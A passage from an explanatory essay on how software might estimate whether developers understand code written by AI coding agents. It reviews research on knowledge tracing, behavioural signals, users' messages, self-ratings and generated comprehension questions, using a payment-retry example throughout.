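Students who accepted changes file by file scored 0.16 higher on comprehension, or about two questions, than those who let the system accept them automatically. They also already knew more about web programming. In a regression by Balepur and colleagues, a background difference of this size was associated with about 0.06 higher comprehension, which would explain roughly a third of the gap. After this adjustment, file-by-file acceptance was still associated with the highest comprehension and automatic acceptance with the lowest. But the averages for these two methods come from seven and six students, and the researchers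 call all of these analyses exploratory.

Accepting changes one file at a time may not cause understanding, since careful users may be more likely both to work this way and to understand the changes. A tracing model can still use this behavior as a signal, because a signal only has to correlate with understanding. But if the software required everyone to accept changes file by file, careless users would do it too, and the signal would lose its value.

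Scores on the questions also varied with how students prompted the agent. The nine who translated the task's requirements into programming terms averaged 0.743, and the five who reported bugs for the agent to fix averaged 0.692. Students who copied the requirements into the prompt averaged 0.654, and the six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 0.635. Background scores were similar across these groups, so they explain less of the difference. Copying is still a poor signal because 25 of the 27 students did it at some point.

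Some students' reasons for not reviewing code had nothing to do with how well they understood it. Two felt no need to check the changes because they could see the game working in a preview. Another rarely reviewed anything but recognised that this would be "detrimental in the long run". A developer who can see a payment go through on a test page has the same reason to skip reviewing the code that handles a missing reply.

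### The attribution problem

In an algebra tutor, the quality of the finished product is better evidence of understanding than a click, because the student produces the answer. With an agent, it is hard to tell how much of a good result to credit to the person. The background quiz in Balepur and colleagues' study shows how serious this *attribution problem* is.

Students with higher quiz scores built more accurate games if they used the chatbot, but not if they used the agent, because nearly all the agent users' games were good. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their code better. Novices with an agent submitted programs as accurate as the experts' but understood them less. Knowing how accurate a student's game was barely improved the prediction of their comprehension, raising the share of variation explained from 0.40 to 0.42.

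Correct code is weaker evidence of a developer's understanding when an agent helped write it. Suppose that without an agent, 80% of developers who understand safe retries would handle timeouts correctly, compared with 20% of those who don't. Correct handling is then four times as likely from a developer who understands, a likelihood ratio of 4. With an agent, the figures might be 95% and 90%, and the ratio drops to 1.06. In BKT terms, the agent has raised the guess rate from 0.2 to 0.9. Better agents would push both figures closer to 100%, making correct code even weaker evidence of understanding.

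Version histories lose value for the same reason. A developer who wrote a file by hand probably knew what was in it, but the history may now list a developer as the author of thousands of lines they have never read.

Tutoring systems have a smaller version of this problem, which they avoid by counting only first attempts made without hints. A session with an agent contains few unaided attempts, so software would have to look for actions the agent leaves to the developer.

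### Edits, rejections and tests

A manual edit is the closest equivalent to an entry in a worksheet. Suppose a developer makes the service wait longer before retrying a payment and, in the same edit, makes it keep its keys for longer. Few people would do both without understanding that a late retry needs the original key. Renaming a variable doesn't take that knowledge, so software would have to interpret what each edit does. A developer can also paste in a line from a colleague or another AI system. The absence of edits isn't evidence either way, because a developer who understands the code perfectly may find nothing to change.

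A rejection may mean the developer has spotted an error, which is strong evidence of understanding. But developers also reject changes because they dislike the style, want a smaller change, or can't follow the code and prefer to be safe. To tell these reasons apart, the software could run the rejected version against a simulated provider and check whether it charges the customer twice. Counting edits and rejections without looking at their content seems to be of little use, since the students who overrode the agent in Balepur and colleagues' study scored 0.661, almost the same as those who clicked "Accept all".

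Tests show the most about a developer's understanding when the developer decides what to test. To simulate a payment provider that charges the card and then fails to reply, a developer has to know that this can happen. Running the existing tests takes one command, and people often rerun them because the last run failed. In the study of ten developers by Qiao and colleagues, P08, who explained the work well but passed few tests, spent a larger share of the session on command-line tests than the average for any other group. That time may reflect repeated failures as much as understanding.

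The five developers with higher understanding scores in that study also asked the agent to check its own work less often, in 15.2% of their prompts compared with 21.9% for the other five. Most of this gap comes from P08, who rarely asked for checks, and P06, who asked for them often and could explain nothing. Without these two developers, the figures are about 17% and 20%. The share of time each group spent on its own checks, such as testing or inspecting the application, differed by at most 4.8 percentage points for any one activity.

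### Speed, pauses and undo

Before coding agents existed, researchers tried to infer skill from the logs of ordinary software. Grossman and Fitzmaurice (2015), in *An Investigation of Metrics for the In Situ Detection of Software Expertise*, recorded 14 people using AutoCAD, a technical drawing program, in their everyday work for two to four weeks. Two experienced architects then watched each participant work in a laboratory for about an hour and rated their expertise.

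In the logs, users whom the experts rated higher completed commands faster and paused less. Completion time per command explained 49% of the variation in the ratings, and the number of short pauses per command explained 30%. Several other plausible signals showed no significant relationship with the ratings, including how often people used undo or erase, how many different commands they used and how many commands they entered per minute. Years of experience and self-rated expertise didn't predict the ratings either.

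With only 14 people, a measure has to explain about 28% of the variation to be statistically significant, so the result for pauses only just qualifies. Grossman and Fitzmaurice also warn that they tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. Despite these limits, novices and experts undid actions at similar rates, which is a useful warning against assuming that undo is a sign of trouble.

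Command speed is probably less informative in a session with an agent, because the agent issues most of the commands. AutoCAD expertise is also a general skill that people build up over years, whereas the developer's understanding of the billing service is a few hours old. The best predictor in the study was success on short laboratory tasks that each required one command, rather than any passive signal. It explained 79% of the variation in the ratings.

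Self-ratings predicted understanding better when people judged something more specific. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students' ratings of how well they understood the program they had just built explained about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores.

Microsoft tried using passive signals in the 1990s. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that estimated which of about 40 problems a user was having. It applied Bayesian inference to pauses, menu searches, undone actions and the words in requests for help.

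The team first tested whether people could do the job. Experts in another room watched users' screens and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they were typically uncertain about it and about what help would be worth giving. When they guessed wrong, users often took the advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned, which made the guess look right. Software that interrupts a developer to explain timeouts could make the same mistake if it treated the time the developer then spent on that code as a sign that they had been confused about it.

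In Horvitz and colleagues' model, a pause makes it more likely that the user needs help, but distraction can also cause a pause. A developer who stops for two minutes in front of the retry code may be working out what the key is for or talking to a colleague. The more often people pause for other reasons, the closer the likelihood ratio of a pause is to 1.

A simplified version of Lumiere became the Office Assistant, the animated helper in Office 97. It kept no lasting record of the user's competence and considered only the most recent actions. The Bayesian part responded when users asked for help. *Lumiere Project* reports that a separate set of fairly simple rules decided when the character should appear with a tip, and that the researchers had worried this would distract people. The Office Assistant's interruptions therefore don't show how well Bayesian inference from passive signals would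 work.

### Reading time

The time a developer spends on a change is more useful for ruling out understanding than for establishing it. Nobody can read 40 lines of unfamiliar code in three seconds. Suppose that 5% of developers who understand such a change approve it that quickly, compared with 50% of those who don't. The 5% allows for people who followed the code while the agent was writing it or had already read it in another window. Under these assumptions, the speed of an approval is far more informative than the approval itself. A three-second approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which lowers the estimated probability that the developer understands the change from 0.50 to 0.09.

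A long reading time is harder to interpret because the developer may be studying the code carefully, confused or away from the screen. Reading time also depends on the code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compares people's brain responses to confusing code with a language model's *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected the model finds each piece of text. In one example, both measures were higher for a line that subtracts 1 from a variable in the middle of a larger expression than for a clearer version with the subtraction on its own line. Software might use perplexity to predict which lines would slow most readers down, then compare a developer's reading time with what is normal for that code.

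Research on web searches suggests another limit. For *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions* (2018), Yu, Gadiraju and colleagues asked 468 people to learn about one of 11 topics, such as tornadoes or carpenter bees, by searching the web. Participants took a knowledge test before and after a session averaging about five minutes. The researchers tried to predict the test results from 70 features of each session, including queries, clicks, scrolling and time spent on pages.

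| What the model had to predict | Best accuracy | Always choosing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person learned little, a moderate amount or a lot | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Whether the person's final knowledge was low, moderate or high | 41.8% | 36.5% |

These improvements are small, and somewhat overstated because Yu and colleagues reported the best of many configurations. They also tried a formula that other researchers had fitted to an earlier laboratory study, omitting one input that was missing from their own data. It predicted final knowledge with 33.5% accuracy, worse than always choosing the largest group, so weights that work for one set of users may fail for another.

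Reading time was among the best predictors of how much people learned, but a poor predictor of how much they knew at the end. The longest time a person spent actively on one page correlated at 0.31 with learning and only 0.10 with final knowledge. One likely reason is that people who already know a topic have less to learn and less reason to linger. Similarly, an expert in payment systems may read code in 20 seconds that a novice studies for five minutes, and still understand it better. Estimating someone's current understanding from reading time therefore requires knowing what they understood beforehand.

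The studies of coding agents have conflicting results on whether people who review more also understand more. Balepur and colleagues' most careful reviewers scored highest. But among Qiao and colleagues' developers, the four with low performance and low understanding spent the largest share of their time inspecting the agent's changes before accepting or rejecting them. They may have reviewed more because more was going wrong.

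Time spent watching the agent work was a more consistent signal in that study. The half with higher understanding scores spent 16 percentage points more of their time watching than the lower half did, and the gap is still about 13 points without the person in the higher half who watched most. Watching could teach a developer what the agent did and why, which was part of what the interviews measured. But Qiao and colleagues caution that a screen recording can't show what a person is paying attention to. People leave a window open while they look elsewhere, and they read without moving the mouse.

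### Gaze and brain activity

An eye tracker could show whether a developer had looked at the lines that handle a timeout, or only at the summary above them. It could also record how often they went back to the same lines. *NRevisit* (2025) presents a measure based on how often programmers return to parts of the code. In an experiment with 35 programmers, different versions of the measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with mental effort, as measured from electrical activity in the brain. But effort doesn't show whether a developer understands the code, since one who returns to the retry code four times may be working out what it does or may be failing to understand it.

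In experiments with 50 developers and seven Java tasks, Saraiva (2025) used a model that combined eye movements, brain activity and variations in heart rate to predict scores on comprehension tests. The model reached an AUC of 0.75.

This figure can be compared with an approval if we assume that the model's scores form bell curves of equal width for people who understand and people who don't. A cut-off halfway between the curves would then classify about 68% of each group correctly. A positive result would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 and raise an estimate from 0.50 to 0.68. It would take between six and seven of the independent approvals in the earlier example to raise it as much. The ratio could be lower for a developer whose data wasn't used to train the model, or for work that is less controlled than a short Java task.

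Few employers could expect developers to wear brain sensors for a four-hour session, and even eye tracking records far more about a person than their understanding of the code. The gain would also be limited. A positive reading followed by an approval would raise the estimate from 0.50 to only about 0.71, even if the two signals were independent. Two developers could both produce that result after reading the same retry code, even if only one of them noticed that the agent generates a new key each time.

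## What the user's own words reveal

A developer who types "the retry is creating a new key" has almost certainly noticed the error in the billing service. Users of agents write messages throughout a session, so software can collect this evidence without sensors or interruptions. Turning free text into something a tracing model can score is the hard part. Researchers have done this for conversations between students and tutors, where conditions are much more favourable.

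### Knowledge tracing in tutoring conversations

Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2025), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues Using LLMs*, treat each tutor question as an exercise and the student's reply as an answer. They call this *dialogue knowledge tracing*. GPT-4o labels each reply as right, wrong or not applicable. It also tags each turn with knowledge components from the Common Core, a US list of standards for school mathematics. A tracing model then learns from these labels as it would from worksheet entries.

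The study used two datasets. CoMTA contains conversations between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Removing calculus, which the Common Core doesn't cover, left 153 conversations with 623 labelled replies. MathDial is much larger, with 13,200 labelled replies, but GPT-3.5 played the students and paid workers played the tutors.

Three former mathematics teachers checked GPT-4o's labels on 30 of the Khanmigo conversations. On average they accepted 93% of the right-or-wrong labels and rated the choice of components 3.3 out of 4. All three gave the same rating for the components only 35% of the time, compared with 84% for the right-or-wrong labels.

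GPT-4o saw the whole conversation before labelling any of it, so a tutor's "not quite" could reveal that the previous answer was wrong. Software that makes an estimate during a session can't use the tutor's reply to the latest message, because there isn't one yet. The closest test of this situation is the last turn of each conversation, for which CoMTA supplies the correct labels. GPT-4o matched 76% of them. On the 30 conversations that the teachers checked, GPT-4o matched 83% of the labels and the teachers matched 86%, so these turns are hard for people too.

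Scarlatos and colleagues also built a new tracer by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model, on the labelled conversations. The model uses the conversation up to the tutor's latest question to estimate the probability that the student has mastered each component the question needs. It averages these probabilities to predict the chance of a right answer. The table gives the AUCs.

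| Tracer | Khanmigo conversations | MathDial |
|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| DKT | 0.532 | 0.632 |
| DKT with the text of the conversation added | 0.618 | 0.662 |
| Trained Llama | 0.658 | 0.767 |

BKT and DKT did little better than chance on the Khanmigo conversations. The conversations cover 164 components, with an average of only about seven labelled replies each, which is too few to fit a model. The trained Llama does better on components it has rarely seen because it can use the wording of the question and the component. A single session with an agent would also contain few replies about each component, which favours a tracer that uses the text.

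### Separating the student from the question

One of the Khanmigo conversations shows a weakness in the trained Llama's estimates. The tutor gave the student two points, X and Z, and asked what information would help to find a point Y between them, three times as far from X as from Z. The student correctly began by calculating the distance between X and Z. When the tutor asked how to use this distance to find Y, the student wrongly divided it by three instead of four. The model predicted both results correctly, but only by lowering its estimate that the student could divide a line in a given ratio from 0.62 to 0.35 straight after a right answer. The next question was harder, but the model had no separate way to record that, so its estimate fell even though the student hadn't forgotten anything.

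In *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate the student's ability and, separately, the difficulty of the tutor's next question. They combine the two with the item response formula that Cook and colleagues used for UNVaMP, except that they subtract difficulty instead of adding easiness, and training sets how much the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction. Without that adjustment, a student with an ability of 1 has a 0.73 chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 0.27 chance on one of difficulty 2. In the billing session, "What is the key for?" and "Will a customer who reloads the page pay twice?" could both belong to the timeout component, but the second is harder, so a wrong answer to it should count less against the developer.

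This hardly improved the predictions. The AUC rose from 0.649 to 0.653 on about 2,000 conversations with human tutors from the mathematics platform Eedi, and from 0.760 to 0.766 on MathDial. The estimated difficulty of a component correlated at 0.37 with the share of students who got it wrong. The main benefit is that a teacher can see whether the model predicts a wrong answer because the student is weak or because the question is hard.

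Huang and colleagues also report that estimated ability now rises smoothly with practice, as theories of learning predict, but a smooth rise doesn't show that the estimates are right. In their example conversation, the estimate climbs from 0.22 to 0.63 even though the student answers four of five questions wrong. They suggest that the tutor's guidance was helping despite the errors. They may be right, but a model that had only learned to raise its estimate after every turn would produce the same curve, and they had no separate test of what this student had learned.

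### When the user gives the instructions

Dialogue knowledge tracing depends on a tutor who keeps asking questions that have known answers. Scarlatos and colleagues found that even with such a tutor, students often replied with a question of their own, skipped ahead to the solution or asked for a different problem. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that knowledge tracing assumes a stream of answers to set questions, whereas in conversation the evidence has to be drawn from free-form language. Only 20 of the 88 studies of language-model tutors they examined explicitly estimated what the learner knew.

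In an agentic session, unlike in tutoring, the user sets the tasks and asks the questions, and the agent answers. The table lists five things the developer in the billing example might write and how much each reveals about what the developer understands.

| Message | What it suggests | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Add retries for failed payments." | The developer wants retries | They may know nothing about how to make retries safe |
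| "The retry has to reuse the first key." | They know what the key is for and have spotted the error | A colleague or another AI system may have spotted it |
| "Why do we save the key before sending the request?" | They know the order of the steps, but perhaps not the reason for it | The agent's summary may have given the order |
| "The provider ignores repeat charges anyway, so drop the key." | They don't know that the provider needs the key to recognise a repeat | They may be right about this particular provider |
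| "Looks good." | They are willing to continue | They may not have read the change |

A bare instruction is weak evidence of what a user understands, and such instructions can make up most of a session. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, 79% of the agent users' 152 prompts copied the task's requirements. A detailed instruction is stronger evidence. For example, a developer who writes "if there's no reply within ten seconds, resend the request with the same key" knows how to retry a payment safely. But this shows general skill rather than understanding of the product, because the instruction describes what the developer wants and the agent may have built something else.

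A correction is the best evidence of product understanding in the table. The developer has compared what the agent built with what it should do, and software can check the developer's claim by running the code against a simulated provider. The correction is also unprompted, like a student's first attempt without hints. But developers can only correct an agent that makes mistakes, so corrections will become rarer as agents improve.

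A wrong assumption is equally valuable because it shows what the developer has misunderstood. An agent can also correct it before it causes harm, but not if it simply obeys the instruction to drop the key.

Typing "looks good" is weak evidence of understanding for the same reasons as clicking to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a report that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. In the study's own survey, 21% of respondents said they approved requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and not reading any of it. The study therefore warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, and they are no better as a sign of understanding. A refusal can be unclear too, since the developer may object to one action or to the whole approach.

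### Why questions can point either way

People ask questions both because they are confused and because they understand enough to see what is missing, so counting questions would be nearly useless for estimating what someone understands. The prompt for rating expertise in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes novices as asking vague questions or ones "based on incorrect assumptions", and experts as asking about deeper implications.

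Suppose that 30% of developers who understand the timeout handling ask a question about it, and so do 30% of those who don't. The fact that someone asked has a likelihood ratio of 1. Now suppose that the questions differ (all these figures are invented):

| Question | Asked by those who understand | Asked by those who don't | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
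| "What is this key?" | 2% | 25% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| "Does the key survive a restart between the two requests?" | 28% | 5% | 5.6 | 0.85 |

A developer who asks about a restart must already know that the retry needs the original key and that the service has to store the key somewhere. Software could compare these assumptions with the code and score them as it would an answer. What happens on a restart is a separate component, which the developer probably doesn't know yet. One question can therefore raise the estimate for one component and lower it for another.

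A developer who asks a question may already know the answer and be testing the agent, and one who uses a term may be repeating it from the agent's last message. Once the agent has replied, the developer's next remark on the subject may only repeat the reply, so it should count as weak evidence of understanding, like a student's entry after a hint.

The experiment by Balepur and colleagues gives some evidence that the kind of question a student asks is related to what they understand. Among the students with the limited chatbot, those who asked for a specific small step, such as how to get the row and column of a square, averaged 0.85 on the comprehension test. Those who reported an error or asked for a fix averaged 0.78. But the first group also scored much higher on the background quiz, 0.66 compared with 0.49, so the questions may mainly have reflected what the students knew before they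 started.

### Guessing what a user knows from ordinary conversation

Some systems already build a model of the user from conversation, but most estimate something other than understanding. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that infers the user's goals, constraints and preferences. The second agent keeps records of past sessions, summarises each one and combines the summaries into a profile. When the coding agent receives a vague request, it can check the profile and find, for example, that the developer likes small edits and wants a test for each new function.

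The profile helped. On a benchmark with simulated users and records of their earlier sessions, the paired agents solved 59.7% of tasks, compared with 18.1% for the coding agent alone. In a three-week trial, 17 developers accepted 86% of the second agent's 174 suggestions, in full or with changes. These results show that the system is good at working out what developers want, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test what the developers understood. A preference for small edits doesn't indicate whether someone knows what the payment key is for. The same kind of memory could store estimates of understanding, but the estimates would have to come from another source.

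Estimating expertise directly is harder. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave GPT-4o single questions on many subjects and asked it to rate the person asking on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". Across five runs per question, agreement (kappa) was only 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another. Even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the guesses were right, since the questions came from exam datasets rather than real users. They also point out that anyone can paste in a question full of jargon. They report that asking the user an average of 1.2 questions made estimates nearly three times as accurate, although their system learned what to ask by practising on simulated users.

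More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) tested how well language models could estimate what people knew from 27,188 messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It compared the estimates with 27 people's ratings of their own knowledge on a scale from 0 to 100. The best of seven models was off by 21 points on average and the worst by 33. If the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 50 would be off by 25 on average. Beyond a minimum, having more messages from a person didn't consistently reduce the error. Because the study used self-ratings, a correct estimate of an overconfident person's knowledge would have counted as an error.

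In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025) tested participants' knowledge directly. They argue that ordinary conversations with a shopping assistant reveal little about what people know, because people stick to familiar features. They therefore designed a game in which each participant read a story about someone's needs, such as photographing birds in flight, and talked to the assistant to find the hidden product that fitted the story. Participants also rated their own knowledge and answered a technical questionnaire about the product type. Researchers can therefore compare what participants said with what they knew, but the questionnaire covers cameras or bicycles in general, not something an agent has just built. The game also addresses a problem that would remain in an agentic session, where a developer who never mentions timeouts may understand them perfectly or not know that they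 matter.

### Reading the model's internal picture of its user

Another approach is to look inside the language model instead of asking it for an estimate. A *probe* is a simple program that predicts a fact, such as the user's level of education, from the numbers a model computes as it processes a conversation. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, which seemed to show that the model represents information about its user internally.

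*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the model's internal numbers were needed. A program that counted only short sequences of words and letters, with no language model at all, did almost as well:

| Attribute | Probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The users in these conversations were role-played, and their messages revealed their attributes. The model may still represent its user internally, but these probe accuracies can't show that it does. To show that a probe detects understanding, researchers would need to test it on developers who write in similar ways but differ in what they know.

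*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) comes closer to the right subject. It averages a model's internal numbers for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracts the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." The result is a direction in the model's internal space, and a text scores higher the further it lies along that direction. But the sentences describe how competent people say they are, so a confident developer who is wrong about the key could still write text that scores high.

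### What developers say they understand

The simplest approach is to ask people how well they understand. In 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24.3% said partially and 0.9% said not at all, but almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. The paper cautions against comparing the two groups directly, since survey respondents picked from set options while interviewees answered in their own words.

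Survey respondents who reported "full understanding" may have meant something limited. 73.0% reported it and 62.6% doubted that agents were always doing what they claimed, so at least 41 people must have given both answers. The two are compatible if people were thinking of the parts they could see. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another had approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something different. The researchers didn't test anyone's understanding, so the survey can't show how many of the 73.0% were right.

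Balepur and colleagues did have test scores, and students' ratings of their own understanding explained about a third of the variation in comprehension and about a fifth of the variation in how well they later extended their programs. If ratings and scores both follow bell curves, someone with an above-average rating has about a 69% chance of an above-average score. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, roughly the same as for Saraiva's combination of eye movements, brain activity and heart rate, and it takes only one question to obtain. This figure may overstate how informative ratings from agent users are, because the analysis pooled them with chatbot users. Chatbot users rated their understanding higher and also scored higher, so some of the agreement comes from the difference between the groups.

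Ratings can correlate with scores and still be much too high. Suppose three developers rate their understanding at 70, 80 and 90 out of 100 and then score 30, 50 and 70 on a test. The ratings correlate perfectly with the scores, because correlation depends only on order and relative spacing, but all three developers overestimate themselves by at least 20 points. Practitioners in general could therefore be overconfident even if the more confident ones do understand more.

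The two groups also answered different questions. The students rated their understanding of one 125-line program minutes after finishing it. The practitioners rated their understanding of how agents such as Claude Code behave, which is harder to judge because agents do many different tasks and much of what they do is out of sight.

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people overestimate how well they understand the way things work. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks, and then to explain step by step how each one works. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. The illusion was much weaker for facts, and people were fairly accurate about procedures and the plots of films. One proposed reason for the illusion is that people mistake what they can see of a working device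 for knowledge in their heads.

A developer who watches a billing service take a payment could easily fall for this illusion. They may sincerely report that they understand the timeout handling and discover their mistake only when they try to explain which requests the service sends. If they rate their understanding after trying to explain it, the rating should be more accurate, and software could score the explanation itself.

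Because the illusion inflates ratings, an admission of ignorance deserves more weight than a claim to understand. Suppose 95% of developers who understand the timeout handling say they do, but 70% of those who don't understand it also say they do. A claim to understand then raises the estimated probability that a developer understands it from 0.50 to only 0.58, while an admission of ignorance lowers it to 0.14. But software has to recognise the admission. When tutors asked students whether they knew a concept and the students said no, GPT-4o sometimes labelled the reply as a correct answer.

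## Asking the user direct questions

The simplest way to find out whether a developer knows what the billing service does after a timeout is to ask. A *probe question* is a question the software asks to measure the user's understanding. It gives the software an answer it can score, which tutoring systems have and agent sessions mostly lack.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the software asks a question about timeouts with four options. A developer who doesn't understand the timeout handling has a 0.25 chance of guessing right, and one who does understand it answers wrong one time in ten. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.25, or 3.6, and raises the estimate that the developer understands from 0.50 to 0.78. It would take about eleven independent approvals, each with a ratio of 1.125, to raise it as much. A wrong answer has a ratio of 0.10/0.75, or 0.13, and lowers the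 estimate from 0.50 to 0.12. Right answers to three independent questions would raise it from 0.50 to above 0.95.

The guess rate is 0.25 only if the wrong options are plausible. To check this, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 of their generated questions without seeing the code, and the students scored 0.38, below the 0.50 expected by chance. Agent software could run a similar check by giving each question to a language model that hasn't seen the service. If the model can work out the answer from general knowledge, so can an expert who hasn't read the code.

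### Questions built from the user's own program

Nobody can prepare questions in advance about a service that an agent wrote an hour ago. Programming teachers have a smaller version of this problem, because every student's program is different. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) describes software that analyses a student's program and generates questions about its lines and variables for the student to answer. The software also gets the correct answers from the program, so it can score multiple-choice replies.

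In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) had 291 engineering students on their second programming course write a short program to average rainfall figures and then answer two or three questions about it. All but 13 of the programs passed their tests, yet 27% of the students got at least one question wrong.

| Question | Right answers | Median course points, right answer | Median course points, wrong answer |
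|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these are variable names in the program? | 249 of 291 | 5,272 | 5,604 |
| From which line can the program jump to this error-handling block? | 207 of 243 | 5,366 | 4,228 |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 281 of 291 | 5,348 | 3,941 |

Students who couldn't pick out the variable names did as well on the course as everyone else. The questions about execution and purpose separated stronger students from weaker ones, although only ten people got the purpose question wrong. Lehtinen and colleagues also summarise a trial of Jask, a similar tool for Java. Students answered more than 80% of questions about the program's text correctly but fewer than half of those about what happens when it runs, and they reported good confidence in their answers to both.

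*Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (Obermüller and Fraser, 2025) extended the method to a visual programming language for children. The tool has 30 types of question and generated 54 million questions from about 600,000 projects. In a classroom trial, 34 ninth-graders answered ten questions about code that the researchers had supplied, which put the students in much the same position as an agent's user. The students then added features to the code. Their scores on the questions correlated at 0.47 with the number of features that worked, so the scores explained about 22% of the variation in that number.

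These results are only indirect evidence that the questions measure understanding of a particular program. A good programmer tends to earn more course points, build more features and answer more questions correctly, whatever program the questions are about.

Language models can write questions without templates. In a small trial reported in *VibeJam* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote 27 questions about websites that people had built with agents, and the researchers found no factual errors in the questions. Users scored 0.875 on questions about which features their website had and 0.625 on questions about which functions its code contained, compared with 0.50 for chance. A person could score 0.625 by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest.

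### Predictions, explanations and planted errors

The wording of a question determines which kind of understanding it tests, and each type has its own way of being answered without any.

| What the software asks | What it tests | How to succeed without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| "Which of these functions sends the payment request?" | Knowledge of what the code contains | Pick the likeliest name |
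| "If the provider times out once, how many requests does the service send?" | Product understanding | Know how such services usually work |
| "What did the agent do about timeouts, and why?" | Process understanding | Repeat the agent's summary |
| "This copy of the retry code contains an error. Where is it?" | Product understanding in detail | Spot a line that would look wrong in any program |

Prediction questions are the most useful for catching the agent's errors, and a test run can supply the correct answer. But a developer can often guess the answer from what the service should do. "Will the customer pay twice?" is a poor question if the answer is no, because nobody would design a billing service to charge twice. Questions about how many requests the service sends, or what happens if the customer reloads the page, are harder to answer by guessing.

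*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes a version for learners, in which the user steps through AI-written code with a sample input and has to predict a variable's next value at points a language model picked out as complex. An air traffic control study published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives another reason to ask about the future. Controllers who better understood what was going to happen had fewer actions left to perform, while those who were better at answering questions about the present had more.

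An explanation can reveal a misunderstanding that multiple-choice options don't cover, but it is harder to score. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 16 people, mostly graduate students, completed one financial task with an ordinary spreadsheet agent and another with an agent that paused at each step to show its formula and reasons. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why. Raters counted how often participants mentioned a step or outcome, a mechanism, a formula, an error by the agent, or a specific cell or value.

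Explanations averaged 4.38 such mentions with the step-by-step agent and 2.94 with the ordinary one, a statistically significant difference. Participants completed about half of the subtasks with either agent, so the difference appeared in their explanations but not in their finished spreadsheets. But participants could also raise their count by talking more, and the step-by-step agent had shown them the formulas and reasons that earned points, so some of the gap may come from repeating what they had seen.

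A stricter score would require something the agent hadn't supplied. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a rubric for a beginners' programming course that reserves its top level for students who can anticipate unusual cases and the consequences of changing the code. Whether software can apply such a rubric depends on the model. According to *Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?* (2025), GPT-4 correctly diagnosed the faults in fewer than half of the explanations with prompting alone, and in just under 60% after further training. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what they can do.

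Asking users to find planted errors avoids the problem of scoring free text. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java method themselves and produce another with a chatbot. The researchers then inserted errors, such as a changed comparison or a number off by one, and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written than in the chatbot's code, and finished 20% faster. The gap is modest, perhaps because a reader can find some errors by checking the code against the task description. To test a developer this way on a billing service, the software would have to plant the error in a separate copy of the code, and the developer would have to trust it to do so.

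### Freezing the task, or asking while it runs

Questions about current awareness have a longer history. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the displays and ask the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), for example, operators answered 18 yes-or-no questions after each trial, six for each of these three levels of awareness, drawn from a bank of 91. One question might be whether a pump was switched on. Another might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which requires knowing how several pumps interact. A yes-or-no question has a guess rate of 0.5, so a right answer at most doubles the odds that the operator knew it,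 and a useful score requires many questions.

Researchers using the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) ask operators one question at a time while the task continues and the displays stay visible. Operators can postpone a question until they are ready. The researchers record both the accuracy and the speed of each answer, on the theory that knowing where to find something is part of being aware of it. Strybel and colleagues cite work in which response times predicted how well novice air traffic controllers performed, even after allowing for differences in cognitive skill.

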